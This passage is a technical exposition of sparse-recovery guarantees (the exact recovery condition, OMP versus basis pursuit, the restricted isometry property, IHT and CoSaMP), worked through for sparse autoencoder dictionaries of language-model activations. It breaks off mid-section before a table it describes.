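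Σ |cᵢ| < 1 for every direction wⱼ outside S.

In matrix notation, c = (WₛᵀWₛ)⁻¹Wₛᵀwⱼ, where Wₛ contains the active columns of W. This is easy to compute for a single S, but a dictionary has far too many possible supports to check them all.

Many slight overlaps can break the condition, just as one large overlap can. Suppose 40 active directions are perpendicular to each other and wⱼ has the same inner product with each of them. The coefficients add up to 1 once each inner product reaches 1/40, even though the projection of wⱼ is then only 0.16 long and wⱼ is almost perpendicular to the whole active set.

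**Why OMP then chooses correctly at every step**

1. Suppose every direction chosen so far is active. The activation h and its current approximation are both sums of active directions, so the residual r is one too.
2. Because r lies in the span of the active directions, only the projection of wⱼ onto that span affects its inner product with r. Hence ⟨wⱼ, r⟩ = Σ cᵢ⟨wᵢ, r⟩.
3. The right-hand side is at most Σ |cᵢ| times the largest |⟨wᵢ, r⟩| among the active directions. Since Σ |cᵢ| is below 1, some active direction matches r strictly better than wⱼ does.
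4. OMP therefore chooses an active direction. It never repeats a choice, so after at most k steps it has all the active directions it needs, and the refit gives their exact strengths.

Steps 1–3 also apply to plain matching pursuit, which selects only active directions and approaches the true code but may never reach it exactly.

**Why basis pursuit also succeeds**

1. Let x be the true code and x′ any other code for h. Since the active directions are linearly independent, x′ must use at least one direction outside S.
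2. In the sum Σ x′ⱼwⱼ, replace each outside direction by its projection onto the span of the active ones. The total is still h, because h already lies in that span. Since h can be written in only one way with the active directions, collecting terms must give the code x.
3. Each replacement turns a strength of size |x′ⱼ| into strengths whose absolute values add up to |x′ⱼ| Σ |cᵢ|, which is less than |x′ⱼ|. Collecting terms cannot increase the total.
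4. The sum of absolute values is therefore strictly smaller for x than for x′, so basis pursuit returns x.

For OMP, the condition is also necessary in the worst case. Suppose the coefficients cᵢ of some outside direction wⱼ have absolute values adding up to 1 or more. Because the active directions are linearly independent, their span contains an activation whose inner product with each wᵢ is +1 or −1, matching the sign of cᵢ. Its inner product with wⱼ is Σ |cᵢ|, which is at least 1, so wⱼ matches this activation at least as well as any active direction, and OMP can choose wⱼ on its first step. OLS makes the same first choice and so fails on the same activation. Soussen and colleagues proved that OLS, like OMP, always succeeds when the condition holds.

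### The same coherence bound for both methods

To turn the condition into a limit on k, we bound the coefficients using overlaps alone.

1. The difference between wⱼ and its projection is perpendicular to every active direction wᵢ. Taking inner products with wᵢ gives cᵢ + Σ cₗ⟨wₗ, wᵢ⟩ = ⟨wⱼ, wᵢ⟩, where l runs over the other k − 1 active directions.
2. Move the sum to the right-hand side, take absolute values and add up the k equations. The overlaps of wⱼ with the active directions total at most μ₁(k). Each |cₗ| appears multiplied by the overlaps of wₗ with the other active directions, which total at most μ₁(k − 1).
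3. Hence Σ |cᵢ| ≤ μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) Σ |cᵢ|.
4. If μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1, this inequality forces Σ |cᵢ| to be below 1.

So OMP and basis pursuit both recover every code with at most k active features if

μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1.

Since μ₁(m) is at most mμ, either method recovers the code whenever (2k − 1)μ < 1, or k < ½(1 + 1/μ). The same bound guarantees a unique code, so the limits calculated earlier from coherence, such as 15 active features at best for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, also apply to these recovery guarantees.

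No method can have a better guarantee that depends only on μ. The simplex of six directions has μ = 0.2, just too high for the bound to cover k = 3, and its codes with three active features are not unique. *Exact Recovery Conditions for Sparse Representations with Partial Support Information* (Herzet, Soussen and colleagues, 2013) credits Cai and Wang with showing that such a dictionary exists for every k.

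Cumulative coherence gives a weaker guarantee for recovery than for uniqueness. The earlier dictionary, with one pair of directions at a cosine of 0.5 and all other overlaps at most 0.033, has unique codes up to k = 8, but μ₁(1) + μ₁(2) is already 1.033, so the recovery formula covers only k = 1. The formula counts the large overlap twice, once between two active directions and once between an active and an inactive direction, but a single pair cannot be both. If we repeat the derivation and count the pair once, the total is at most 0.5 + (2k − 2) × 0.033, which stays below 1 up to k = 8. A few strongly overlapping pairs therefore limit recovery less than the general formula implies.

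Dictionaries with more structure allow a higher limit. For two orthonormal bases, Tropp shows that both methods recover every code with fewer than about 0.914/μ active features. In the 1,024-dimensional example, this guarantees recovery for k up to 29, slightly below the uniqueness guarantee, which holds for k up to 31.

A good initial guess at which features are active also raises the limit on how many can be recovered. Herzet and colleagues start OMP from a guess that contains g correct features and b wrong ones, and modify basis pursuit so that it penalises only features outside the guess. With k active features, both versions succeed if the coherence μ < 1/(2k − g + b − 1). At the lowest possible coherence for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, ten correct guesses and no wrong ones raise the limit from 15 active features to 20. If half the guesses are wrong, the limit stays at 15.

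### Four directions in three dimensions

Beyond the coherence bound, the two methods can disagree completely. Take

w₁ = (1, 0, 0), w₂ = (0, 1, 0), w₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529), w₄ = (0, 0, 1)

and the activation h = (1, 1, 0). The coherence is 0.6, so the bound covers only codes with one active feature.

OMP proceeds as follows:

1. The inner products of h with the four directions are 1, 1, 1.2 and 0. OMP chooses w₃ at strength 1.2, which leaves the residual (0.28, 0.28, −0.635).
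2. The inner products of the residual are 0.28, 0.28, 0 and −0.635. OMP chooses w₄.
3. Refitting gives w₃ a strength of 1.667 and w₄ a strength of −0.882. The residual is now exactly zero, so OMP stops.

Plain matching pursuit alternates between w₃ and w₄. Every two steps multiply its residual by 0.28, so it approaches the OMP code without reaching it.

Basis pursuit chooses the code for h with the smallest sum of absolute values. W sends only the multiples of (0.6, 0.6, −1, 0.529) to zero, so every code for h has the form (1 − 0.6t, 1 − 0.6t, t, −0.529t). For t between 0 and 1.667, the sum of absolute values is 2 + 0.329t. The sum also increases as t falls below 0 or rises above 1.667, so the minimum is at t = 0, where the code is (1, 1, 0, 0).

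| Method | Code | Sum of absolute values | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMP | (0, 0, 1.667, −0.882) | 2.55 | 0 |
| Basis pursuit | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

Basis pursuit and OMP each return a code with two active features, but the codes have no active features in common. OMP is wrong about every feature if features 1 and 2 produced the activation, and basis pursuit is if features 3 and 4 did. We cannot determine which pair produced it from the activation alone, or by comparing reconstruction error or sparsity, because the codes are equal on both. The smaller sum of absolute values is evidence for features 1 and 2 only if we have an independent reason to expect small sums.

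If we know that strengths are never negative, we can rule out the code with −0.882, which leaves features 1 and 2 as the only answer. OMP restricted to non-negative strengths still chooses w₃ first, but it adds w₁ and w₂ in the next two steps, and the last refit sets the strength of w₃ to zero. If w₄ were reversed to (0, 0, −1), however, features 3 and 4 would explain h with strengths 1.667 and 0.882, so both codes would be non-negative and the ambiguity would return.

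*Polar Polytopes and Recovery of Sparse Representations* (Plumbley, 2005) shows that OMP can also sometimes find the right code by running for more than k steps, even where the exact recovery condition fails. If we remove w₄ from the example, OMP still starts with w₃, but after three steps it has selected all three remaining directions and correctly gives w₃ a strength of zero. With w₄ present, OMP stops after two steps because its residual is already zero.

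### The null space property

The exact recovery condition fails for features 1 and 2 in this example. The projection of w₃ onto their plane is 0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂, and the coefficients sum to 1.2, which is above the condition's limit of 1. Basis pursuit still recovers every code on these two features because it requires only a weaker condition.

A support S has the null space property if every non-zero vector z with Wz = 0 satisfies

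Σ |zᵢ| over i in S < Σ |zⱼ| over j outside S.

Herzet and colleagues credit this condition to Gribonval and Nielsen. It holds exactly when basis pursuit recovers every code with support in S:

1. Any other code for the same activation is x + z for some such z. Adding z lowers the sum of absolute values by at most Σ |zᵢ| on S and raises it by Σ |zⱼ| outside. If the property holds, the sum therefore goes up, and basis pursuit returns x.
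2. If the property fails for some z, use the entries of z on S as a code. The remaining entries, with their signs reversed, give another code for the same activation, and its sum is no larger. Basis pursuit then has no reason to prefer the code on S.

In the example, z = (0.6, 0.6, −1, 0.529). The absolute values of the entries sum to 1.2 for features 1 and 2 and to 1.529 for features 3 and 4, so the property holds for the first pair and fails for the second.

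The exact recovery condition implies the null space property, since it guarantees that basis pursuit recovers every code on S. The example shows that the reverse is false. Both conditions concern supports on which a method never fails, so OMP can still recover some codes that basis pursuit misses. On features 1 and 2, OMP fails only for some strengths. It fails when the two strengths have the same sign and the weaker is more than two thirds of the stronger. If the strengths are 1 and 0.5, the inner product of h with w₃ is 0.9, so OMP correctly chooses w₁ and then w₂. On features 3 and 4, OMP finds the code in the table, which basis pursuit misses.

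Unequal strengths help OMP because they make the strongest feature stand out. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, found that greedy subtraction suits language-model activations, where a few strengths are much larger than the others, but has less of an advantage on vision-model activations, where strengths are more even. Soussen and colleagues proved that in some dictionaries, OMP can never recover certain sets of features, whatever their strengths. Basis pursuit can fail in the same way, but OLS can recover any linearly independent set for some choice of strengths.

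Plumbley reports Donoho's result that, when n is at least d + 2 and d is more than 2, basis pursuit can recover every code with k active features only if k is at most (d + 1)/3. In 768 dimensions this limit is k = 256, while random directions have unique codes up to k = 384. Between the two limits, basis pursuit misses some codes even though they are the sparsest possible.

### Fuchs's condition and the signs of the strengths

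The null space property covers every code on a support. For a single code, Fuchs found a condition that depends on which features are active and whether each strength is positive or negative, but not on how large the strengths are. Basis pursuit returns x if the active directions are linearly independent and some vector v in activation space satisfies

- ⟨v, wᵢ⟩ = +1 for each active feature with a positive strength, and −1 for each with a negative strength;
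- |⟨v, wⱼ⟩| < 1 for every other feature.

*Recovery of Short, Complex Linear Combinations via ℓ1 Minimization* (Tropp, 2005) gives a direct proof. For the true code x, ⟨v, h⟩ = Σ xᵢ⟨v, wᵢ⟩, which equals the sum of the absolute values of x. For any other code x′ that produces h, ⟨v, h⟩ = Σ x′ⱼ⟨v, wⱼ⟩. None of these inner products exceeds 1 in absolute value, and those for directions outside the true code are below 1, so the sum of the absolute values of x′ must be larger. Plumbley proved the converse, that such a vector v exists if basis pursuit returns x as its only answer.

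In the four-direction example, v = (1, 1, −0.5) works for the code (1, 1, 0, 0). Its inner products with w₁ and w₂ are 1, and those with w₃ and w₄ are 0.94 and −0.5. For codes on features 3 and 4, v = (0.39, 0.39, 1) works, up to rounding, if both strengths are positive. If feature 3 is positive and feature 4 negative, the first two entries of v must add up to about 2.55, so they can't both be below 1. Basis pursuit therefore recovers features 3 and 4 when their strengths have the same sign but not when the signs differ, as they do in the OMP code.

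A simpler test uses the shortest v that meets the requirement on the active features. The inner product of this v with an outside direction wⱼ is Σ cᵢ sign(xᵢ), where the cᵢ are again the coefficients of the projection of wⱼ. Terms in this sum can cancel, but for the worst possible signs none do, and the test becomes Σ |cᵢ| < 1, the exact recovery condition.

This cancellation can matter a lot when many features are active. Consider a dictionary of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 chosen at random to be active, all with positive strengths. For a typical outside direction, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to about 1.2, so the exact recovery condition fails. But the coefficients are positive and negative about equally often, and their sum is usually between −0.25 and 0.25. In roughly nine out of ten random draws, the sum is smaller than 1 in absolute value for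 all 4,056 outside directions, and basis pursuit recovers the code for any positive strengths. For the same dictionary, the coherence bound guarantees recovery only up to about three active features.

This calculation assumes random directions, with no special relation between the active features and the others. If several active features overlap positively with the same inactive feature, as features 1 and 2 do with w₃, the terms add up instead of cancelling. Non-negative strengths then don't help satisfy the simpler test, although they may still rule out rival codes.

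### Activations that are only approximately sparse

Tropp observes that activations with an exact code of fewer than d features form a set of volume zero, so even slight random noise almost always destroys exact sparsity. He therefore goes beyond exact recovery and compares OMP with the best approximation that uses k features. If μ₁(k) ≤ 1/3, the error of OMP after k steps is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest possible error. At the lowest possible coherence for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, this guarantee holds for k up to 10, and at k = 10 it limits OMP's error to 7.8 times the smallest possible.

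Tropp also proves that each feature the greedy method chooses belongs to the best set of k features, as long as the error remaining before that choice is large enough compared with the error the best set leaves. With k = 10 and the same dictionary, it must be at least 7.5 times as large. Before the first choice, the remaining error is h itself, so even that choice is guaranteed only if the best ten features leave less than about 1.8% of the squared length of h unexplained.

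The Lasso can add false features even when there is no noise. At its solution, every active direction has an inner product of exactly λ with the residual, in absolute value, and no other direction may have more. Suppose the Lasso returned only features 1 and 2 for h = (1, 1, 0). Their strengths would be 1 − λ and the residual would be (λ, λ, 0), whose inner product with w₃ is 1.2λ. Since this exceeds λ, the Lasso must also activate feature 3. For λ below 0.7, the solution is

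(1 − 1.43λ, 1 − 1.43λ, 0.71λ, 0).

At λ = 0.1 this is (0.857, 0.857, 0.071, 0). Basis pursuit, the limit as λ goes to zero, returns only features 1 and 2, but the Lasso includes feature 3 for every positive λ in this range. When the exact recovery condition holds and there is no noise, the Lasso activates exactly the true features for small enough λ. Otherwise, a threshold on the strengths can remove a small false feature, but it will also remove any real feature that is equally weak.

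## The restricted isometry property and what it adds

Guarantees based on coherence, which depends only on pairs of feature directions, stop at about √d active features. The restricted isometry constant depends on larger sets of directions, and guarantees based on it allow a number of active features almost proportional to d. Coherence-based guarantees don't distinguish basis pursuit from OMP, but at this larger scale basis pursuit can recover every sparse code, while OMP stopped after k steps cannot. However, nobody knows how to compute the restricted isometry constant for a dictionary of realistic size.

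### Eigenvalues of small Gram matrices

The restricted isometry constant of order s, written δₛ, is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖x‖²

holds for every code x with at most s active features. It is the largest relative change in squared length that W makes to any such code. Candès and Tao introduced it, and a dictionary has the restricted isometry property when the constant is small enough for the theorem in question.

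For a fixed set of s features, ‖Wx‖² equals xᵀGx, where G is the s × s Gram matrix of inner products between their directions. The ratio of ‖Wx‖² to ‖x‖² then ranges from the smallest eigenvalue of G to the largest. So δₛ is the largest distance between 1 and any eigenvalue of G, across all sets of s features. If the directions are perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1 and δₛ is zero.

For two directions with cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, so δ₂ equals the coherence μ. For larger sets, Gershgorin's theorem keeps every eigenvalue within the largest total overlap of 1:

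δₛ ≤ μ₁(s − 1) ≤ (s − 1)μ.

The simplex of six directions, in which every pair has cosine −0.2, attains this bound. It multiplies the squared length of a code with s equal strengths by 1 − 0.2(s − 1), which reaches zero at s = 6. Random directions usually stay well within the bound because their overlaps have mixed signs and mostly cancel. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, a coherence of 0.19 gives a useless bound of 15, but the Gram matrix of a typical set has eigenvalues between about 0.5 and 1.7.

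The restricted isometry constant therefore helps only if we can bound the eigenvalues without using coherence. If we use coherence to bound them, the convex threshold of 0.707 below guarantees recovery of up to 11 active features for the best possible set of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions. Applying the coherence condition directly guarantees recovery of up to 15.

### Why codes with k features need order 2k

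The difference between two codes with at most k active features has at most 2k non-zero entries. Applying the definition to this difference gives

(1 − δ₂ₖ)‖x − x′‖² ≤ ‖Wx − Wx′‖² ≤ (1 + δ₂ₖ)‖x − x′‖².

If δ₂ₖ is below 1, two different codes can't produce the same activation. We can also show this using spark, but δ₂ₖ gives a minimum distance between the two activations as well. *CoSaMP* (Needell and Tropp, 2008) notes that certain Vandermonde matrices, whose columns are successive powers of a list of numbers, are unsuitable for recovery even though every set of 2k columns is linearly independent. Some of those sets are so close to dependent that quite different codes produce almost the same measurements.

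With noise, two codes that each have at most k active features and reproduce h to within ε are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ) apart. At δ₂ₖ = 0.5, this is about 2.8ε. The bound does not provide a way to find either code.

### The convex threshold

Candès's note *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (2008) gives the best-known condition for finding a sparse code efficiently. Basis pursuit recovers every code with at most k active features if the dictionary's restricted isometry constant δ₂ₖ is less than √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. The proof shows that the null space property holds for every support of size k.

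1. Take a non-zero z with Wz = 0. Put its k largest entries, by absolute value, in block 0, the next k in block 1, and so on, and let z₀, z₁, … be the parts of z in these blocks. Let A be the sum of absolute values in block 0 and B the sum in all the later blocks. We need A < B.
2. No entry in a block is larger than the average entry of the block before. The length of each part is therefore at most 1/√k times the sum of absolute values in the previous block, and the lengths of z₂, z₃, … add up to at most B/√k.
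3. If two codes have at most k active features each and none in common, the inner product of their activations is at most δ times the product of the codes' lengths. Since W(z₀ + z₁) = −W(z₂ + z₃ + …), taking the inner product of both sides with W(z₀ + z₁) gives (1 − δ)‖z₀ + z₁‖² ≤ √2 δ‖z₀ + z₁‖B/√k.
4. A is at most √k times the length of z₀, so A ≤ √2 δB/(1 − δ). The factor in front of B is below 1 exactly when δ < √2 − 1.

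Cutting z into blocks wastes something, and a series of papers raised the threshold to 0.472, 0.497 and beyond. Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, ended the series with

δ₂ₖ < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

They wrote the smaller entries as a weighted average of sparse vectors instead of dividing them into blocks, and applied the restricted isometry constant to each vector. Their threshold at order tk, for any t ≥ 4/3, is √((t − 1)/t), which is 0.816 at order 3k and 0.866 at order 4k. They also proved that these thresholds cannot be raised for large k. For example, when k is at least 100, there is a dictionary with δ₂ₖ below 0.757 for which basis pursuit fails to recover some code with k active features.

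The same condition controls errors under noise. Suppose the noise has length at most ε, and we choose the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce h to within ε. If the true code has at most k active features, Cai and Zhang's bound on the distance from it is

2ε√(2(1 + δ₂ₖ)) / (1 − √2 δ₂ₖ).

The bound on the recovery error is 4.3ε at δ₂ₖ = 0.2, 8.1ε at 0.414 and 24ε at 0.6, and it grows without limit as δ₂ₖ approaches 0.707. If features beyond the k strongest are also active, the bound gains a term proportional to the sum of their absolute strengths divided by √k.

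### Why random directions need only about k log(n/k) dimensions

Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008), in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*, combine two ingredients, the concentration of random inner products and a count of how many points it takes to cover a ball. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Fix one code x of length one. Over random dictionaries, ‖Wx‖² averages 1, and the probability that it misses by more than δ is at most about e^(−cδ²d) for some constant c.
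2. Fix a support of size s. The codes of length one on it form a sphere in s dimensions. We can choose a finite set of points, whose number grows exponentially with s, such that every code on the sphere is close to one of them. If W nearly preserves the length of every chosen point, it nearly preserves the length of every code on the support.
3. There are at most (en/s)^s supports of size s. Multiplying by the number of points on each gives the number of events that must all go well, and its logarithm is about s log(n/s) plus a multiple of s.
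4. The total probability of failure is small once cδ²d exceeds that logarithm, so d must be at least a constant times s log(n/s)/δ².

Basis pursuit needs only a fixed δ at order 2k, so the number of dimensions it requires is a constant times k log(n/k). Needell and Tropp cite results of Kashin and of Garnaev and Gluskin showing that any dictionary with δₛ ≤ 0.1 needs at least a constant multiple of s log(n/s) dimensions, so no dictionary can do better by more than a constant factor.

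For 40 active features out of 4,096, k log(n/k) is about 185. With 65,536 features it is about 296, so having sixteen times as many features increases the required number of dimensions by only 60%. A guarantee based on coherence needs on the order of k² dimensions, and k² is 1,600 here. These figures omit constant factors, which matter a great deal in a space of 768 dimensions. For this reason, Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2009), in *Compressed Sensing*, developed more precise bounds for dictionaries with Gaussian entries.

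### OMP in k steps needs a much smaller constant

The first restricted isometry guarantee for OMP, from Davenport and Wakin's *Analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit using the Restricted Isometry Property* (2009), required δₖ₊₁ < 1/(3√k). After several improvements, Mo (2015), in *A Sharp Restricted Isometry Constant Bound of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, found the exact threshold. OMP recovers every code with k active features in k steps if

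δₖ₊₁ < 1/√(k + 1).

At k = 40 this is 0.156. For the proof, suppose OMP has chosen only active directions so far. Its residual r is then Wx for some code x on the active features, and we can rescale so that x has length one. Let M be the largest absolute inner product of r with an active direction, and let wⱼ be an inactive direction with ⟨wⱼ, r⟩ = a > 0.

1. ‖r‖² is the sum of the terms xᵢ⟨wᵢ, r⟩, which is at most M times the sum of the |xᵢ|, and so at most √k M.
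2. Let t = −(√(k + 1) − 1)/√k, and let eⱼ be the code with only feature j active, at strength 1. Multiplying out the squares gives ‖W(x + teⱼ)‖² − ‖W(t²x − teⱼ)‖² = (1 − t⁴)(‖r‖² − √k a).
3. Both codes on the left have at most k + 1 active features. By the definition of δₖ₊₁, the left-hand side is at least (1 + t²)(1 − t² − (1 + t²)δₖ₊₁), and this is positive when δₖ₊₁ < (1 − t²)/(1 + t²) = 1/√(k + 1).
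4. Hence √k a < ‖r‖² ≤ √k M, so a < M and OMP chooses an active direction. The same argument applies at every later step.

An example from the discussion of the exact recovery condition shows why the threshold shrinks with k. Suppose there are 40 perpendicular active directions and one inactive direction whose inner product with each of them is 1/40. The Gram matrix of all 41 has eigenvalues 1 ± 1/√40, so δ₄₁ = 0.158, barely above Mo's threshold. If all 40 features are active at strength 1, the inactive direction has the same inner product with the activation as each active one, and OMP may choose it. The 41 directions are linearly independent, so the activation has only one code and basis pursuit recovers it. Mo adjusts the column lengths slightly to produce a failure at exactly 1/√(k + 1).

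Setting δ ≈ 1/√k in the count for random directions gives a requirement of order k² log(n/k) dimensions. For OMP in k steps, the restricted isometry constant therefore gives roughly the same requirement as coherence.

### Rauhut's impossibility result

A better proof could not close the whole gap between OMP and basis pursuit. *On efficiency of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2010) gives the exact form of a theorem that Rauhut proved in 2008. There is a constant c such that, if d ≤ ck^(3/2), most random dictionaries have at least one code with k active features that OMP does not recover in k steps. When n is k times a constant, or k times any fixed power of log k, k^(3/2) grows faster than k log(n/k), so at some sizes basis pursuit recovers every sparse code and OMP in k steps does not.

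We can construct such a code at a realistic size, using 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. We choose one direction, u, and activate the 40 other features whose directions have the largest cosines with u, all at strength 1. These cosines average only about 0.097, but together they give u an inner product of about 3.9 with the activation, compared with about 1.9 for the best-matching active direction. OMP therefore chooses u first, which leaves 39 places for the 40 active features. Basis pursuit still recovers this code in nearly every random draw of the dictionary, although the simpler version of Fuchs's test fails. That version uses the shortest vector v whose inner product with every active direction is 1. This v has an inner product of about 2.9 with u, and Fuchs's condition requires less than 1. But the condition also allows longer choices of v. If we also require an inner product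 of 0.9 with u, the length of v rises only from about 5.5 to 6.0. Its inner products with the other 4,055 inactive directions are then typically about 0.22 in size, and all of them stay below 1 in more than 95% of draws.

The code on which OMP fails depends on the dictionary. *Uniform Uncertainty Principle and signal recovery via Regularized Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2007) cites Tropp and Gilbert's proof that if the code is fixed before the directions are drawn, about k log n random measurements are enough for OMP to succeed with high probability. Rauhut's theorem rules out only a guarantee that one dictionary works for every code.

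### Three ways to repair the greedy method

OMP can sometimes correct a wrong choice by running for more than k steps. Zhang (2010), in *Sparse Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit under RIP*, proved that 30k steps suffice if δ₃₁ₖ ≤ 1/3. This requires only order k log n random dimensions. With noise, the error is at most a constant times the length of the noise, though the code may contain many small false features.

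With 40 active features, 30k steps means 1,200 steps, but in 768 dimensions OMP reaches a residual of zero long before that. The restricted isometry condition can't hold in 768 dimensions either, because any 769 directions are linearly dependent, so every restricted isometry constant of order 769 or more is at least 1. *Online Recovery Guarantees and Analytical Results for OMP* (2012) traces how later proofs reduced the number of steps to 12k and then 6k, although the 6k result needs a constant below 0.033 at order 8.93k. *Exact Recovery of Sparse Signals via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2012) reduced it to 2.8k, or 112 steps for 40 features, and notes that k steps can never be enough to guarantee recovery under a condition that stays fixed as k grows.

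**Keep only the k largest strengths at each step.** Iterative hard thresholding (IHT) starts from x = 0 and repeats

x ← Hₖ(x + Wᵀ(h − Wx)),

where Hₖ keeps the k entries largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. It resembles ISTA for the Lasso, with a fixed number of survivors in place of a penalty. A feature that enters by mistake can leave again at the next step, which is impossible in OMP. Zhao and Luo (2020), in *Improved RIP-Based Bounds for Guaranteed Performance of two Compressed Sensing Algorithms*, proved that IHT recovers every code with k active features if δ₃ₖ < (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The golden ratio enters in the second of two steps:

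1. Before thresholding, the error in the new code is (I − WᵀW) times the old error. The true code, the old code and the new code together involve at most 3k features, and on these the multiplication shrinks the error to at most δ₃ₖ times its previous length.
2. Thresholding can then enlarge the error, but by a factor of at most (√5 + 1)/2 ≈ 1.618. Zhao and Luo give vectors that attain this factor.

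The error therefore shrinks whenever 1.618 δ₃ₖ is below 1. At δ₃ₖ = 0.5, each step removes at least 19% of the error, so 33 steps reduce it a thousandfold. For a Gemma-sized dictionary of 16,384 directions, a step takes about 40 million multiplications, slightly more than one pass through an encoder.

**Choose many features, refit, then prune.** Compressive sampling matching pursuit (CoSaMP), which Needell and Tropp designed, repeats these steps:

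1. Compute the inner products of the residual with all directions, and select the 2k features with the largest absolute values.
2. Add the features already in the code, which gives at most 3k candidates.
3. Fit the strengths of all the candidates by least squares.
4. Keep the k largest strengths, set the others to zero and compute the new residual.

Needell and Tropp assumed δ₄ₖ ≤ 0.1 and proved that each round at least halves the error, until it reaches a level set by the noise and by any features beyond the k strongest. Ten rounds then reduce the initial error about a thousandfold. Foucart and Rauhut raised the permitted constant to 0.4782, and Zhao and Luo raised it to 0.5102.

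### Which greedy methods match convex recovery

The fourth column of the table shows approximately how far the largest eigenvalue is from 1 for a typical set of random directions of the size each theorem uses. This approximation comes from the standard formula for large random matrices, 2√(s/d) + s/d. At these sizes, the true values are about 0.05 lower.

| Method | Recovers every code with k active features if | Best possible threshold? | Typical set, d = 768, k = 40 | Random dimensions needed, up to constants |
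|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | δ₂ₖ < 0.707 | yes, for large k | 0.75 | k log(n/k) |
| OMP, k steps | δₖ₊₁ < 1/√(k + 1) | yes | 0.52 (limit 0.156) | more than k^(3/2), at most k² log(n/k) |
| OMP, 30k steps | δ₃₁ₖ ≤ 1/3 | not known | at least 1 | k log(n/k) |
| IHT | δ₃ₖ < 0.618 | not known | 0.95 | k log(n/k) |
| CoSaMP | δ₄ₖ < 0.510 | not known | 1.12 | k log(n/k) |

IHT, CoSaMP and OMP with extra steps match basis pursuit in how the number of dimensions they need grows with k, and in keeping the error proportional to the noise. OMP in k steps does not. None of the greedy methods has a threshold as high as basis pursuit's. IHT's threshold of 0.618 on δ₃ₖ can't be compared directly with basis pursuit's 0.707 on δ₂ₖ, because δ₃ₖ is never smaller than δ₂ₖ. Cai and Zhang also give thresholds for basis pursuit at the higher orders. On δ₃ₖ, theirs is 0.816, compared with 0.618 for IHT,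 and on δ₄ₖ it is 0.866, compared with 0.510 for CoSaMP.

Basis pursuit has better thresholds than OMP, but it doesn't do better on every activation. Zhang observes that the Lasso often does better when the active strengths are similar and OMP when they decay rapidly, which is consistent with Vompa's results on activations from vision and language models. The bad code constructed above is an example of the first case, since its strengths are equal.

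### Nobody can check the property at this scale

Computing δ₈₀ directly for 4,096 directions requires checking about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 directions, the same sets as for the spark. Needell and Tropp call the defining inequalities "computationally difficult to check", and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) makes the same point about learned dictionaries.

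It is easier to show that the restricted isometry condition fails than to show that it holds. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix for any set of 80 directions give a lower bound on δ₈₀, so a single set with a bound of 0.707 or more proves that the condition fails. The simplest upper bound that covers every set is cumulative coherence, which is about 8 for 79 overlaps among these random directions, far too high to certify that δ₈₀ is below 0.707.

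Engineers who design their own measurements can use a random matrix without checking that it has the restricted isometry property, because one of sufficient size has it with overwhelming probability. Interpretability researchers can't rely on this, because a language model's feature directions come from training, and we can't assume that they behave like independent random draws.

### The convex condition at language-model sizes

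The constants never decrease as the order grows, because a code with two active features also has at most 2k active features. So δ₂ₖ is at least δ₂, which is the coherence, and one pair of directions with a cosine of 1/√2 (about 0.707) or more violates the convex condition for every k. In the earlier example, "puppy" is the scaled sum of "dog" and "young" and has a cosine of exactly 1/√2 with each, so the condition fails even at k = 1. Basis pursuit still recovers every code with a single active feature as long as no two directions are parallel.

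A pair of opposite directions is even worse, giving δ₂ = 1. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stored features in such pairs, and Nelson and colleagues cite a finding that the dictionaries of trained sparse autoencoders often contain nearly opposite directions. Like the other classical conditions, the restricted isometry property ignores signs, so it fails for these pairs even when feature strengths are known never to be negative.

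Random directions have no such pairs, but they also fail the theorem's condition when k = 40 and d = 768. The formula in the table gives 0.75 for a typical set of 80, and the correction for finite size lowers this to about 0.7, which is at the threshold. But the constant depends on the worst set, and bad sets are easy to find. Among 4,096 random directions, the 80 with the largest absolute cosines to an arbitrary vector have a Gram matrix whose largest eigenvalue is about 2, so δ₈₀ is at least about 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for this dictionary. Basis pursuit still usually recovers 40 randomly chosen positive features, as calculated earlier, but only a typical-case guarantee can cover that result.

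At these sizes, Nelson and colleagues measured the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1 on sets of 80 features that an autoencoder's encoder ranked highest for the same input. The average was about 0.10 for dictionaries trained on synthetic data with random directions, close to the 79/768 that theory predicts for random directions. It was 0.18 for a TopK autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, so its directions that respond to the same input overlap more than random ones do. The largest distance on a set is at least the square root of the average squared distance, or about 0.43 for the Pythia dictionary. Because this lower bound is below 0.707, it does not settle whether the condition holds, even on the sets they measured. They lowered the average to 0.11 by penalizing it during training, as part of their data-restricted version of the property.

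## What can be guaranteed when some features overlap strongly

If even one pair of feature directions has a cosine of 0.9, the coherence guarantee covers only codes with one active feature, and the restricted isometry condition for basis pursuit fails, however well the other directions are spread out. Recovery can still succeed, but proving a guarantee requires either further assumptions about the codes or the dictionary, or a weaker goal than recovering the full code.

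### Two overlapping directions in noise

Suppose we already know that only features 1 and 2 are active, and we want their strengths. Their directions have cosine c, and the noise has variance σ² along every direction. Least squares multiplies the inner products of h with w₁ and w₂ by the inverse of their Gram matrix, which gives estimates with these variances:

- each strength: σ²/(1 − c²)
- the sum of the two strengths: 2σ²/(1 + c)
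- the difference between them: 2σ²/(1 − c)

The last column of the table covers a slightly different case, in which exactly one of the two features is active, at strength 10σ. It gives the chance that the inactive feature's direction matches h better than the active feature's direction does.

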